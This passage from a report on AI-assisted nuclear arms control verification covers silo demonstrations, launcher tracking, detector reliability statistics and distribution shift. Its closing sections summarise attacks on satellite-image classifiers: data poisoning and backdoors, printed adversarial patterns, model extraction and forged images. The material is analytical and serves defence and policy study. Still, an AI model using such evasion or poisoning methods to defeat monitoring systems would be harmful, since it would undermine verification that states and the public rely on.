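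5. Another random number picks one of the two silos, and the state opens it the next day.

Without the added random numbers, an outsider could run all 300 silo names through the hash function and see which results were on the list.

Suppose the state cheats by loading 150 silos. Only 150 are then empty, so 50 of the 200 entries on its list must be false if every silo appears once. Each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of checking a false entry, and four demonstrations over two years have a 68 per cent chance of checking at least one. To be sure of passing, the state would have to unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards. Patton and Podvig think that other states would probably notice this.

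But the state could also list 50 of its empty silos twice. Every entry would then lead to an empty silo, and the random numbers would make the duplicates look different. To guard against this, Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries each time, though they acknowledge that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this example it is about one in 400 per demonstration. If the state published a new list each time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of being caught in ten years. If it had to keep the same list, observers could compare all the revealed entries, and the chance would rise to roughly 80 per cent. However, keeping the same list would prevent the state from moving missiles into silos that it had listed as empty.

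The timing may also need tightening. Patton and Podvig write that a day's notice guarantees that the state cannot remove a missile from the chosen silo. This looks optimistic if loading takes about 12 hours and unloading takes no longer. A later draw, or frequent satellite passes over the two revealed silos, would reduce the risk.

A satellite may be able to verify that a missile silo is empty without seeing inside, by showing that its door has stayed open. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a state is unlikely to leave a loaded silo open to the weather for long. Alternatively, the state could broadcast the opening live and paint a pattern on the ground beside the silo. Satellites could photograph the pattern days later to confirm where the broadcast took place.

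Patton and Podvig also suggest placing barriers in front of weapon stores so that a state could show during a crisis that it was not preparing its weapons for use. They outline field experiments in which a team would move metal objects and put them back to test whether radar satellites could detect the difference. Until someone runs such tests, it is unclear how small a disturbance the satellites could detect.

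The drawback of acting alone is that the state decides what to demonstrate. Opening an empty silo proves nothing about mobile missiles or submarines, and a rival that doubts the result has no right to ask for another check. The method suits a state that wants to reassure others and has little to hide.

### Disputes over a model's output

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) examines how AI and other new technologies could affect arms control. Vaynman points out that AI is better suited to repeated events than to rare ones such as treaty violations. But she argues that much of the activity around a violation is routine, such as preparations, construction and communications, so models can learn normal patterns and flag departures from them.

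Identifying bombers or launchers is easier than finding a secret enrichment plant, because states build many of each type to the same design. One base can provide images of many vehicles, as the University of Missouri team found with missile sites. Under a cooperative agreement, the host state could also provide training examples by parking its vehicles in the open. But Vaynman warns that models trained on an adversary's data may be especially easy to fool.

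Results are also difficult to explain to the accused state, because nobody can fully trace why a neural network produced a particular answer. That state could therefore dismiss an alarm as a software error. Vaynman proposes supporting accusations with commercial images, which a government can publish without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Morić and Korda also favour commercial images, and they propose a joint commission to settle technical disputes. Inspectors would then use the model only to decide where to look, and the images would serve as the evidence.

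This works well for a bomber at the wrong base, which anyone can see, but less well for the radar alerts at weapon stores. The accused state could blame an alert on rain or a maintenance vehicle, and an ordinary photograph might show no change to the road.

The parties might also disagree about whose model to use. If one side's model counts 61 launchers and the other's counts 58, each has reason to suspect the other of adjusting its software. Vaynman doubts that the United States could convince a rival that an American AI tool had only the agreed functions, or that it would believe the same claim from a rival. She recommends that the states develop a specialised tool together from the start, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on technical work even when relations were tense. But each state could then use its copy of the tool to practise hiding its weapons.

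### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even an accurate and trusted model might make an agreement less attractive. Vaynman bases this argument on what she and Andrew Coe call the transparency-security trade-off, in which the information a state needs to check an agreement can also help it to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons has also learned where the base is and perhaps how its guards work. If a state expects the other side to learn too much, it may prefer an arms race to an agreement.

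The trade-off does not apply to things satellites can already see, because checking them for an agreement reveals nothing new. Vaynman therefore expects small, cheap satellites to make agreements more likely, and she expects the same of AI when states use it to analyse images they can collect without consent.

She is more pessimistic about using AI in inspections that need the host's permission, because they require what she calls "demonstrable control", the ability to prove to the host that a monitoring tool collects only what the parties agreed. A fixed camera offers a good deal of control because both sides can check what is in its view, but an AI model offers little because the host cannot predict what it might infer by combining a harmless detail with other intelligence. Overall, she concludes that AI makes agreements less likely.

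AI has improved greatly since Vaynman wrote. This weakens her complaint that its failures are unpredictable but strengthens her argument about control, because a more capable model can extract more information from the same image.

Under Morić and Korda's proposal, how much a state would give away depends on the weapon. Opening a silo reveals little, since rivals already know its location and a satellite hundreds of kilometres up cannot measure fine details of the missile. Showing a road-mobile launcher is more sensitive because its safety depends on rivals not knowing where it is.

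### Counting launchers without targeting them

Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide, while the United States has no such launchers. Even New START inspectors could not count all of Russia's, because the base had an hour after they announced a visit before it had to stop all movement. The inspectors observed that this was often long enough for Russia to drive launchers out. Analysts might count more of them by applying machine learning models to satellite radar images taken without notice, but the same images and models could also help an enemy follow the launchers after they left the base.

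Some fear that a state could find and destroy all its rival's launchers before they fired. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) says that AI, combined with more drones and satellites, could let countries find and threaten each other's nuclear forces. *ai and isr*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites researchers who thought a moderately sized group of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas almost continuously. It argues that a disarming first strike would then become a real option, and that rivals would have to assume the other side was planning one. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* discusses "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they take off, and warns that AI-assisted intelligence could make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces easier to begin.

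A state that feared such a strike could keep more launchers on the road in peacetime, which would expose them to accidents and theft. It could plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, which would leave little time to discover a false alarm. Or it could build more missiles so that some would survive, which would defeat the purpose of an arms limit.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI has made a disarming strike practical. Satellites do not yet provide continuous real-time coverage, so a launcher can move unobserved. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, a satellite last imaged it 30 minutes before an attacker fires, and the missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was imaged. If one warhead can destroy a launcher within 4 kilometres, the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover that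 area. Even with continuous tracking up to the moment of firing, the attacker would need about 25, because the launcher could travel 20 kilometres during the missile's flight.

These figures assume that the launcher can go in any direction. If it had to stay on roads that can carry its weight, the search area would be much smaller. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in 10 minutes, which would reduce the number of warheads needed from 25 to about three. Better tracking could therefore matter a great deal to a small country with few suitable roads, and much less to Russia.

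The attacker would also have to find nearly every launcher. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would leave five on average, each with a missile that could destroy at least one city. Verification can tolerate more missed launchers than a strike can, because an inspector can correct the count the next month.

Decoys, including those designed to fool a classifier, make the attacker's task harder still. Empty silos can do the same. Around 1980 the United States considered building 5,800 shelters for 310 missiles and moving the missiles among them, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter. A state that relies on this uncertainty would not want to reveal all its empty silos. Patton and Podvig's procedure would reveal only a few each year.

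Submarines are probably the strongest reason to doubt that AI will soon make nuclear forces vulnerable. Radar barely penetrates seawater and light does not travel far through it, so better analysis of satellite images cannot reveal a submarine on deep patrol. Vaynman notes that swarms of small drones could improve detection, but they would have to search large areas of ocean. Morić and Korda propose counting submarines only in port, which would reveal little about where they hide.

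Countries that depend more on mobile launchers, or whose submarines are easier to detect, have more to fear from better tracking. Morić and Korda expect China to become more willing to discuss nuclear risks as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If China came to believe that the United States could track its launchers, that confidence would fall, even if the belief was wrong. An attacker that overestimates its ability to track launchers and submarines is also dangerous. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian news site, describes the fear that one side will believe it can already see everything.

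Morić and Korda's rules for mobile launchers would limit how much an agreement added to these risks. A state could use one marking for all the launchers at a base instead of a separate code for each, and remove or cover it when they went on patrol. Inspectors could then count the launchers at the base without being able to identify any of them elsewhere. Counting would require only occasional checks, whereas an attacker would need to know the location of each launcher within minutes of firing. But the agreement could not stop either state from using its own satellites and models to look for launchers on patrol.

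## Measuring whether a detector is reliable enough

Analysts should know how often a detector is wrong before they use it to look for enrichment plants or count launchers. Developers usually report its accuracy on a set of test images. That figure can be a poor guide to a real search, where targets are much rarer and the landscape may be unfamiliar.

### Why most alarms are false

As an illustration, suppose an agency divides a region into a million image tiles, 20 of which contain a secret nuclear site, and its detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector flags 18 of the 20 sites and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless tiles. Its precision is therefore 18 out of 1,018, or 1.8 per cent, and analysts must reject about 56 false alarms for every site they find.

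The same result follows from a formula for the odds:

odds that a flagged tile is real = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Before a flag, the odds that a tile contains a site are about 1 to 50,000. Dividing the 90 per cent recall by the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate gives 900, so a flag multiplies those odds by 900 but still leaves a site improbable. For flags to be right half the time at the same recall, the detector could make only one false alarm in about 56,000 harmless tiles.

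Agencies can add a second check instead. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the real sites and 2 per cent of the false alarms:

| Stage | Real sites left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Plus an independent second check | About 16 | 20 | 45% |
| Plus a second check that shares the detector's errors | About 16 | 500 | 3% |

The improvement to 45 per cent depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both models have learned to associate long, fenced, white-roofed buildings with enrichment, the second will wrongly flag many of the same warehouses as the first. In the last row, the second check removes only half the false alarms, which achieves very little. Developers should therefore test the second check on the tiles that the first wrongly flagged, because a test on random harmless tiles will make it look better than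 it is. Trade records or a thermal image are more likely to provide an independent check than another model applied to the same photograph.

*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real search for rare sites, biogas plants in eastern France. Plants appeared in half of the training images, 9 per cent of the validation images and 0.5 per cent of the images covering the whole department of Marne. The detector's precision was 95 per cent on validation images at the resolution used for the search, but 81 per cent across the region.

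Even calculating the 81 per cent figure required people to inspect the flagged places. Of the 311 places that the detector flagged, 188 were in the team's database and another 63 were real plants missing from it. Anyone relying on the database alone would have counted those 63 as errors and put the precision at 60 per cent. This problem is severe in a search for undeclared nuclear sites, because the sites it is meant to find are never on the list used to check the results.

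The French team reduced false alarms in two ways. First, it checked whether each candidate contained the expected digestion tanks and piles of biomass, which raised the share of plants the detector could find without any false alarms from 62.5 to 95 per cent on the validation images. Second, it retrained the detector with its most confident mistakes as examples of harmless ground. Adding more plants to the training data helped less, because most of them looked alike.

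### Setting the threshold

Suppose the agency can run its detector at three thresholds, and an analyst needs an hour to reject each false alarm. The best choice depends on how many hours of work the agency would accept to avoid missing one site:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Sites missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss equals 100 hours | If it equals 500 hours | If it equals 20,000 hours |
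|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 6 | 100 | **700** | 3,100 | 120,100 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | **2,000** | 41,000 |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,500 | **30,000** |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold finds one more site but adds 9,000 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if avoiding a missed site justifies spending 20,000 hours, but not if it justifies only 500.

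The general rule compares the expected costs for a single tile. If p is the probability that the tile contains a site, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, the agency should check the tile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. This is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should check every tile with a probability above 1 in 501, or 0.2 per cent. Most of those tiles will be harmless, as the agency should expect if its threshold is right.

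Developers often choose a threshold by maximising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Cannaday and colleagues chose theirs this way when searching for Chinese missile sites, using known sites and the ground around them, and it worked because they kept all 16 sites. But in the example above, maximising F1 would mean choosing the high threshold, which misses six of the 20 sites.

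The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. An analyst who orders another image may lose an hour, but the harm is much greater if the IAEA asks a state for access to what turns out to be a furniture factory. In military targeting, where the United States uses a system called Maven, a false alarm can lead to deaths. An agency might reasonably use a low threshold to choose places for a closer look and demand much stronger evidence before it makes an accusation.

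Some agencies will not have enough staff to check everything the rule recommends. They can rank the candidates and work down the list, but they should know how far down the real sites tend to be. In Cannaday and colleagues' list of 354 candidates, real missile sites ranked 63rd on average, so analysts who stopped after the first 50 would have missed at least one.

### What a clean search shows

If analysts reject every flag in a region, a site may still be there. How far the search should reassure them depends on the probability they gave to a secret site beforehand, P, and on the chance that the search would have found it, R:

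probability after a clean search = P × (1 − R) ÷ [P × (1 − R) + (1 − P)]

R is the chance that the whole search process would find the kind of site a state would try to hide. Suppose analysts start with a 20 per cent probability that such a site exists. If R is 90 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers that probability to 2.4 per cent. But the detector's 90 per cent recall was measured on known sites, so it does not establish that R is 90 per cent.

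That chance could be much lower. Suppose half of all secret sites are inside mountains or ordinary-looking buildings and have no recognisable features. The detector flags 90 per cent of the others, and analysts correctly identify 80 per cent of the sites it flags. R is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36 per cent, and the clean search lowers the probability only from 20 to 14 per cent. A starting probability of 50 per cent would fall only to 39 per cent.

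Repeating the search with new images may reveal a site that cloud or shadow hid the first time, but it will not reveal one that never looks suspicious. Under the same assumptions, analysts who began at 20 per cent could not get below 11 per cent however many times they searched. To get lower, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as procurement records or an inspection.

The calculation also assumes that nobody has tried to fool the model. A state that knew how the search worked could choose a site the model would be likely to miss, which would bring R closer to zero.

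### How little 20 test sites can prove

All these calculations need a figure for recall, but developers usually have few real sites from which to estimate it. If a detector finds 18 of 20 test sites, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 per cent. A detector with a true recall of 68 per cent would find 18 or more of 20 sites about one time in 40, and one with a true recall of 99 per cent would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

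At the low end of that range, the detector would miss six or seven sites in the million-tile search instead of two. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true recall of 83 per cent.

Developers would need roughly 140 sites to narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side of 90 per cent. This might be possible for nuclear power stations. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) describes a collection of 202 usable images of 185 different plants. But developers also need some of those plants for training, and there are far fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants. Taking ten photographs of each of 20 sites does not make up for having too few sites, because a model that fails to recognise a building in one photograph will probably fail in the others.

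Harmless images are much easier to find, but developers need many of them. If a detector makes no false alarms on n harmless tiles, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Cannaday and colleagues tested their missile-site detector on 404 harmless images, so even with no false alarms they could not have ruled out a rate of about 0.7 per cent, seven times the rate in the million-tile example. Developers would need to test about 3,000 harmless tiles without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.1 per cent.

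These intervals account for sampling error alone. They are valid only if the test sites are a random sample of the sites the detector will be used on, but known nuclear sites are probably not a random sample of secret ones.

### Testing on unfamiliar regions

A detector can fail in a new place because the data there don't resemble the data it was trained on. A model that analyses camera images can fail for the same reason when the operator changes the lights. *OT on the Map* (2026) attributes such distribution shifts in satellite data to differences in terrain, season, sensors and imaging conditions. Building styles also vary, so a model trained only on concrete reactor domes may not recognise a reactor in a rectangular hall.

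An ordinary test can hide a detector's poor performance in new regions. If developers assign tiles at random to training and testing, a test tile may lie next to a training tile and show the same soil, the same roofs or the other half of the same building. The model can then score well by recognising the neighbourhood. Developers can prevent this by reserving a whole region for testing.

*An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) reports both kinds of test for models that map the hazard from leached metals at four sites. Within a site, the main model classified 77 to 92 per cent of pixels correctly. When it was trained on three sites and tested on the fourth, it classified 73 to 75 per cent correctly. Always guessing the most common category would have scored about the same, so almost none of the model's apparent skill carried over to the new site.

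A lower score in a held-out region could also mean that the model had less training data. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) rules this out by keeping the amount constant. It compares a model trained to outline shadows in 450 images of two American cities with one trained on 450 images of a third city, and tests both on the third. The models tested on an unfamiliar city mostly erred by giving low scores to real shadows, not by marking shadows where there were none. If nuclear detectors fail in the same way, analysts working in a new country would miss more sites without a surge of false alarms to warn them.

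The French biogas detector had a similar problem. It found 18 of 21 known plants in Marne, which supplied no training images but is surrounded by departments that did. In Brittany, at the other end of the country, it found 96 of 179, or 54 per cent. Its precision fell much less, to 71 per cent, so someone who checked only the sites it flagged would have had little idea that it missed nearly half the plants.

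Larger drops can occur between continents and even between similar disasters. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, tested six detectors on areas or events outside their training data. They measured performance by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds:

| What changed | Drop after training on one area or event | Drop after training on several |
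|---|---|---|
| Climate zone | 7–56% | 6–47% |
| Flooded area, between the United States and India | 51–93% | Not tested |
| Hurricane, within North America | 53–86% | 25–81% |

Training on more varied images usually helped. Al-Emadi and colleagues report that, on images of Hurricane Florence, the best detector scored 40.8 after training on that hurricane, 19.0 after training on a different one, and 30.7 after training on several others. But the added variety did not close the gap, and a developer looking for nuclear sites has a less varied set of images to train on.

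Large pretrained models have not solved the problem either. *EarthShift*, by Doerksen and Kerner, used 11 tasks to compare eight models pretrained on satellite data and found that they performed about 20 per cent worse when the place, date, scale or sensor changed. General-purpose vision models were about as robust.

None of these studies concerns secret nuclear plants, so their percentages do not predict how a nuclear detector would perform. But the results are good reason to repeat the test for each country, season, sensor and type of building that matters. If developers have few sites, they can leave out one country at a time, train on the rest, test on the one left out and combine the results.

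Testing by country is also a matter of fairness. Parada and colleagues write that the IAEA must ensure its methods are technically sound and unbiased. A detector with a higher false-positive rate in one state than in another would expose the first state to more unwarranted questions. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, name Africa and Oceania as regions short of training images.

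Precision can differ between regions even if recall and the false-positive rate do not, because the base rate differs. In *BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset, buildings and other built-up land occupy 2 per cent of the European images but 8 per cent of one of the test sets from outside Europe. An agency therefore has to recalculate precision for each region it searches.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

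The rule for setting a threshold requires a probability, which a model's score provides only if the model is calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Developers check this by sorting answers into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of correct answers. They commonly summarise the result as the expected calibration error (ECE):

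ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and confidence_b is their average score. Suppose a model's 1,000 answers fall into two bins. For the 600 answers in the first bin, the average score is 0.95 and 95 per cent are correct. For the 400 in the second, the average score is 0.80 but only 60 per cent are correct. The first bin adds no error and the second adds 0.4 × 0.2, so the ECE is 0.08.

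A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. A model that gave every tile in the million-tile search a score of 0.00002 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but analysts could not use its scores to decide which tiles to examine.

Scores that were calibrated in training can also become badly wrong in a search, where sites are much rarer. If half the training tiles contained a site, a score of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1 that a tile contained one. In the million-tile search, the odds before looking at a tile are 1 to 50,000 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 99 to 50,000, or a probability of 0.2 per cent. Even if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, a tile with that score is not quite worth checking.

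Developers can use this calculation to correct for a known change in the base rate, but changes in the images are harder to correct for. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned on crops in the United States. The model's accuracy fell from 65 to 40 per cent across four datasets increasingly distant from its training data. On images from outside the growing season, its accuracy collapsed while its average confidence stayed high.

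In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied overconfidence in 16 image networks by adding simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to test images. On clear images, the networks averaged 84 per cent accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Under moderate cloud, average accuracy fell to 34 per cent, and ECE rose above 0.2 for all but one network. Almost all the networks became overconfident, and those pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more so than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

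The two usual corrections, temperature scaling and averaging the answers of several models, did not help much and could not make up for the damage from cloud or noise. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make its scores match its accuracy on a separate set of images. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Lehmann and colleagues found that when images were heavily corrupted, too many wrong answers had high confidence scores for analysts to save labour by reviewing only the answers that the model was unsure about. They used artificial cloud, and an agency can discard badly clouded images. A change that nobody had noticed, such as an unfamiliar style of building, would be harder to screen out.

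Developers seldom measure any of this. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on pretrained geospatial models and found none that reported how well its model's scores were calibrated. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that American intelligence has little doctrine for handling confidence scores. Any official accreditation of models would have to supply that doctrine.

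An agency would learn more by testing two or three candidate models on its own images than by picking the model at the top of a published ranking. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, the order of the networks by calibration on clear images was almost unrelated to their order under moderate cloud. A review of the field by Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) is titled *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*. Even under identical conditions, the leading models are hard to separate. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of the ten best classification models on single datasets and found that their confidence intervals overlapped 73 per cent of the time.

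### Monitoring a detector in use

A detector that passes its tests can still become less accurate as satellites, seasons and building methods change. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete, especially when adversaries modify their equipment. Users therefore have to keep measuring the detector's performance, which is hard in a live search because nobody knows which tiles contain sites.

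The simplest measure is the number of tiles a detector flags. If it usually flags 1,000 a week and suddenly flags 3,000, analysts will notice. They should be equally suspicious if it flags 300, since most of the failures in *ShadowTransfer* and the French search were missed objects.

As with rejected camera footage, a small random sample of the tiles that the detector did not flag would rarely reveal a miss. Checking tiles that scored just below the threshold is more likely to turn up misses.

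An agency can estimate recall by regularly adding images of known sites to the search. If recall drops from 90 to 70 per cent, a batch of 50 such images should yield about 35 detections instead of 45, which is a clear warning. A batch of ten should yield about seven instead of nine, but a detector whose recall was still 90 per cent would find seven or fewer by chance in about one batch out of 14. The images must be new to the model and come from the satellites in current use.

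Software can also look for images that differ from the training data. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes one such method, which its developers tested by training a model on the western half of a European image collection and showing it the eastern half. *SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar signal with others to identify predictions that may be unreliable. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the speed and effectiveness of such tools. Comparing a month's images with the training set can reveal a slight shift, but only at the end of the month, while checking each image gives an immediate but less dependable warning.

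These tools detect unusual images, which are not always the ones a model gets wrong. An image of fresh snow may look very different from the training data and still be easy to classify. An enrichment plant in a standard warehouse would look normal, so the tools would be unlikely to flag it.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the agency will probably retrain the model and then have to test it again. Using the same 20 sites each time gradually makes the test less reliable, because developers keep the changes that happen to improve the score on those sites. The agency should reserve some sites for a final check, even though that leaves fewer for everything else.

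## Guarding against attacks on classifiers and forged images

A detector that passes every test on ordinary images may still fail against someone who is trying to fool it. He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, examines this threat to the analysis of satellite images. The author, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes arms control monitoring as a game between hiders and seekers in which AI can help both. She groups attacks on models into four classes:

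| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model makes chosen errors | A way to get images or labels into the training data |
| Evasion | Alters an object or image so that a trained model misreads it | Access to the scene or the image, and some idea of how the model works |
| Data inference | Works out what the training data contained | Access to the model, or at least to its answers |
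| Model extraction | Builds a copy of the model | The ability to submit many images and see the answers |

Forged satellite images are a related problem, but they can mislead people as well as models.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker who poisons a model usually wants it to work normally most of the time. In a "backdoor" attack, the model learns to treat some small feature as a sign that a place is harmless, so it passes over any site that has it. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless some of the test images contain that feature. A detector could find 18 of 20 test sites whether or not it had a backdoor.

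Developers are most exposed to attack when they use data that outsiders can edit. Checking each example, as the University of Missouri team did with its public list of missile sites, reduces the risk. Each false example also has more influence in a small training set. Five false sites would have made up more than 5 per cent of the 94 the team used for its search.

Jingjie He cites two studies of backdoors in models trained on satellite images, by Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) and by Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2023). In such experiments the researchers control the training data, but a foreign government would first have to gain that control. geoLab, at William & Mary in Virginia, tests attacks and defences for these models in its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* and says "relatively little" is known about either.

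Viewing conditions such as distance and weather matter less for poisoning than for other attacks on a model's accuracy, because false labels harm the model during training, before the satellite takes the picture to be classified. But if a backdoor is triggered by an object on the ground, that object still has to be visible in the satellite image.

### Fooling a trained detector

Researchers have studied evasion much more, and a few have tested it outdoors. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a detector to find cars in overhead images and used a computer to design coloured patterns that lowered its scores. They printed the patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from a height of 40 metres on a building and from a drone at 60 metres.

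The patterns cut the detector's average score for a car by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern lay. If the detector flags anything that scores above 0.5, it would still flag a car that normally scores 0.9 after a 25 per cent cut, to 0.68, but not after an 80 per cent cut, to 0.18. Patterns on the ground around a car worked better than roof patterns when the team added them to images digitally, but worse when the team printed them.

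The conditions favoured the attacker because Du and colleagues knew everything about the detector and had photographed the same street and car park beforehand to design the patterns.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran similar tests on edited images. Adding adversarial patterns to car roofs cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6 per cent. A random pattern cut it to 20 per cent, so covering part of the car accounted for some 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute such drops mainly to the design of the patterns. Simulated bad weather alone cut precision to 34 per cent. The paper's outdoor results come from Du and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm that printed patterns work.

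A satellite image would show much less of such a pattern. The roof sheets covered about one square metre, which is 11 pixels in the best ordinary commercial images, whereas the computer-designed pattern had 32,000 pixels.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of risks to the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how camera distance affects patterns designed to hide vehicles from detection models. Patterns added to images digitally reduced vehicle detection to almost nothing in all three models tested. Printed patterns on a jeep stopped working once the drone climbed above about 30 metres, because its camera could no longer resolve them clearly. Du and colleagues succeeded at 40 and 60 metres with different cameras and models, so height alone does not set the limit. The number of pixels the pattern fills probably matters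 more.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work from operational distances. They conclude that this rules out using one on moving vehicles but not on fixed targets. This is less reassuring for nuclear monitors, because enrichment plants and reactors do not move. The attacker still could not choose the satellite's viewing angle, and the pattern would have to work in changing light and weather.

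The RAND study also argues that repeated images defeat the attack. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This argument is weaker for satellites, because 100 images take more than three months to collect at one a day, and a pattern that fools the model one day will probably fool it the next.

An attacker may not know which model the agency uses. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking a classifier of small everyday photographs that was normally 73 per cent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker knew the whole model, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had to gather separate training data and guessed the model's design wrongly. These were digital attacks on a simple model, but they suggest that secrecy alone gives limited protection.

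Other researchers are more worried about printed patterns. A review led by Shaohui Mei of Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, summarised in The University Network's *Study Reveals AI in Remote Sensing is Highly Susceptible to Attacks*, found that physical attacks can be as effective as digital ones and that weaker detectors are easier to fool. Du and colleagues' street test supports this for roof patterns at 40 metres. Nobody in these studies tested a printed pattern in images taken by a satellite.

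### Stealing training data and copying models

Data inference matters to nuclear monitors because their training data may be secret. If an intelligence agency trained a detector on images of undeclared plants it had found, a state that recovered those images would learn which of its plants the agency knew about and which it had missed. A model trained on the IAEA's surveillance footage could also reveal confidential details of a facility.

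Researchers with full access to a model trained on satellite images have inferred where those images came from. This is harder for an outsider who sees only the model's outputs. Distance, angle and weather do not affect these attacks, because the attacker studies only the software.

Jingjie He explains that an attacker can copy a model by submitting many images, recording the outputs and training a substitute on them. The attacker can then look for weaknesses in the substitute without alerting the owner. The studies of copying that she cites concern other kinds of model, such as those that convert one style of image into another, so it is unclear how many queries an attacker would need to copy a detector of nuclear sites, or how closely the copy would match the original.

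An agency that lets only its own analysts use a model is much less exposed than a company that sells access to one. But even a restricted model may be partly public, because developers with few training examples usually start from a published network, which an attacker can also download. The RAND experiment also showed that an attacker can do great damage with a poor substitute for the model.

CSIAC (2022), a US Defense Department information centre, recommends limiting how often outsiders can query a model. It also recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the result. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and tends to reduce it most for rare types of example. This is a serious drawback for a model that detects nuclear sites, because those sites are the rare examples.

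### Cheaper ways to hide

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. Iran's roofs at Natanz and Isfahan, for example, block the view of both people and models, and building them takes no knowledge of anyone's software. Tunnels hide even more. A pattern printed to hide an object fools only the model, and a brightly coloured one the size of a football field would draw an analyst's attention.

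How seriously agencies should take these attacks depends on how they use their models. When analysts watch a known site, they look at the images themselves, so an attacker gains little by fooling the model. When agencies search a whole region, analysts see only the places the model flags, so an attacker who makes the model miss a site also hides it from the analysts.

Jingjie He adds that patterns could in theory create decoys that would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. The RAND study covered only attempts to make a detector miss things. Ordinary decoys, such as the dummy vehicles armies have used for generations, can have the same effect, and good ones deceive analysts as well as detectors.

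Some military planners are interested in these attacks. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that recommends simultaneously striking the data, algorithms and computing power behind AI-assisted surveillance. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show that the methods work.

For now, roofs and tunnels hinder nuclear monitoring more than printed patterns meant to fool classifiers. They already work against every sensor in orbit, while printed patterns have worked only at close range. Poisoning a classifier's training data deserves more concern than printed patterns because it does not depend on the satellite's view and ordinary testing can miss it. Agencies can also do more to prevent poisoning than any other attack, by controlling their own data.

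### Forged satellite images

People altered overhead images long before AI. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that edited aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields. In 2014 Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with dated images in Google Earth and found they were fabricated, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps*.

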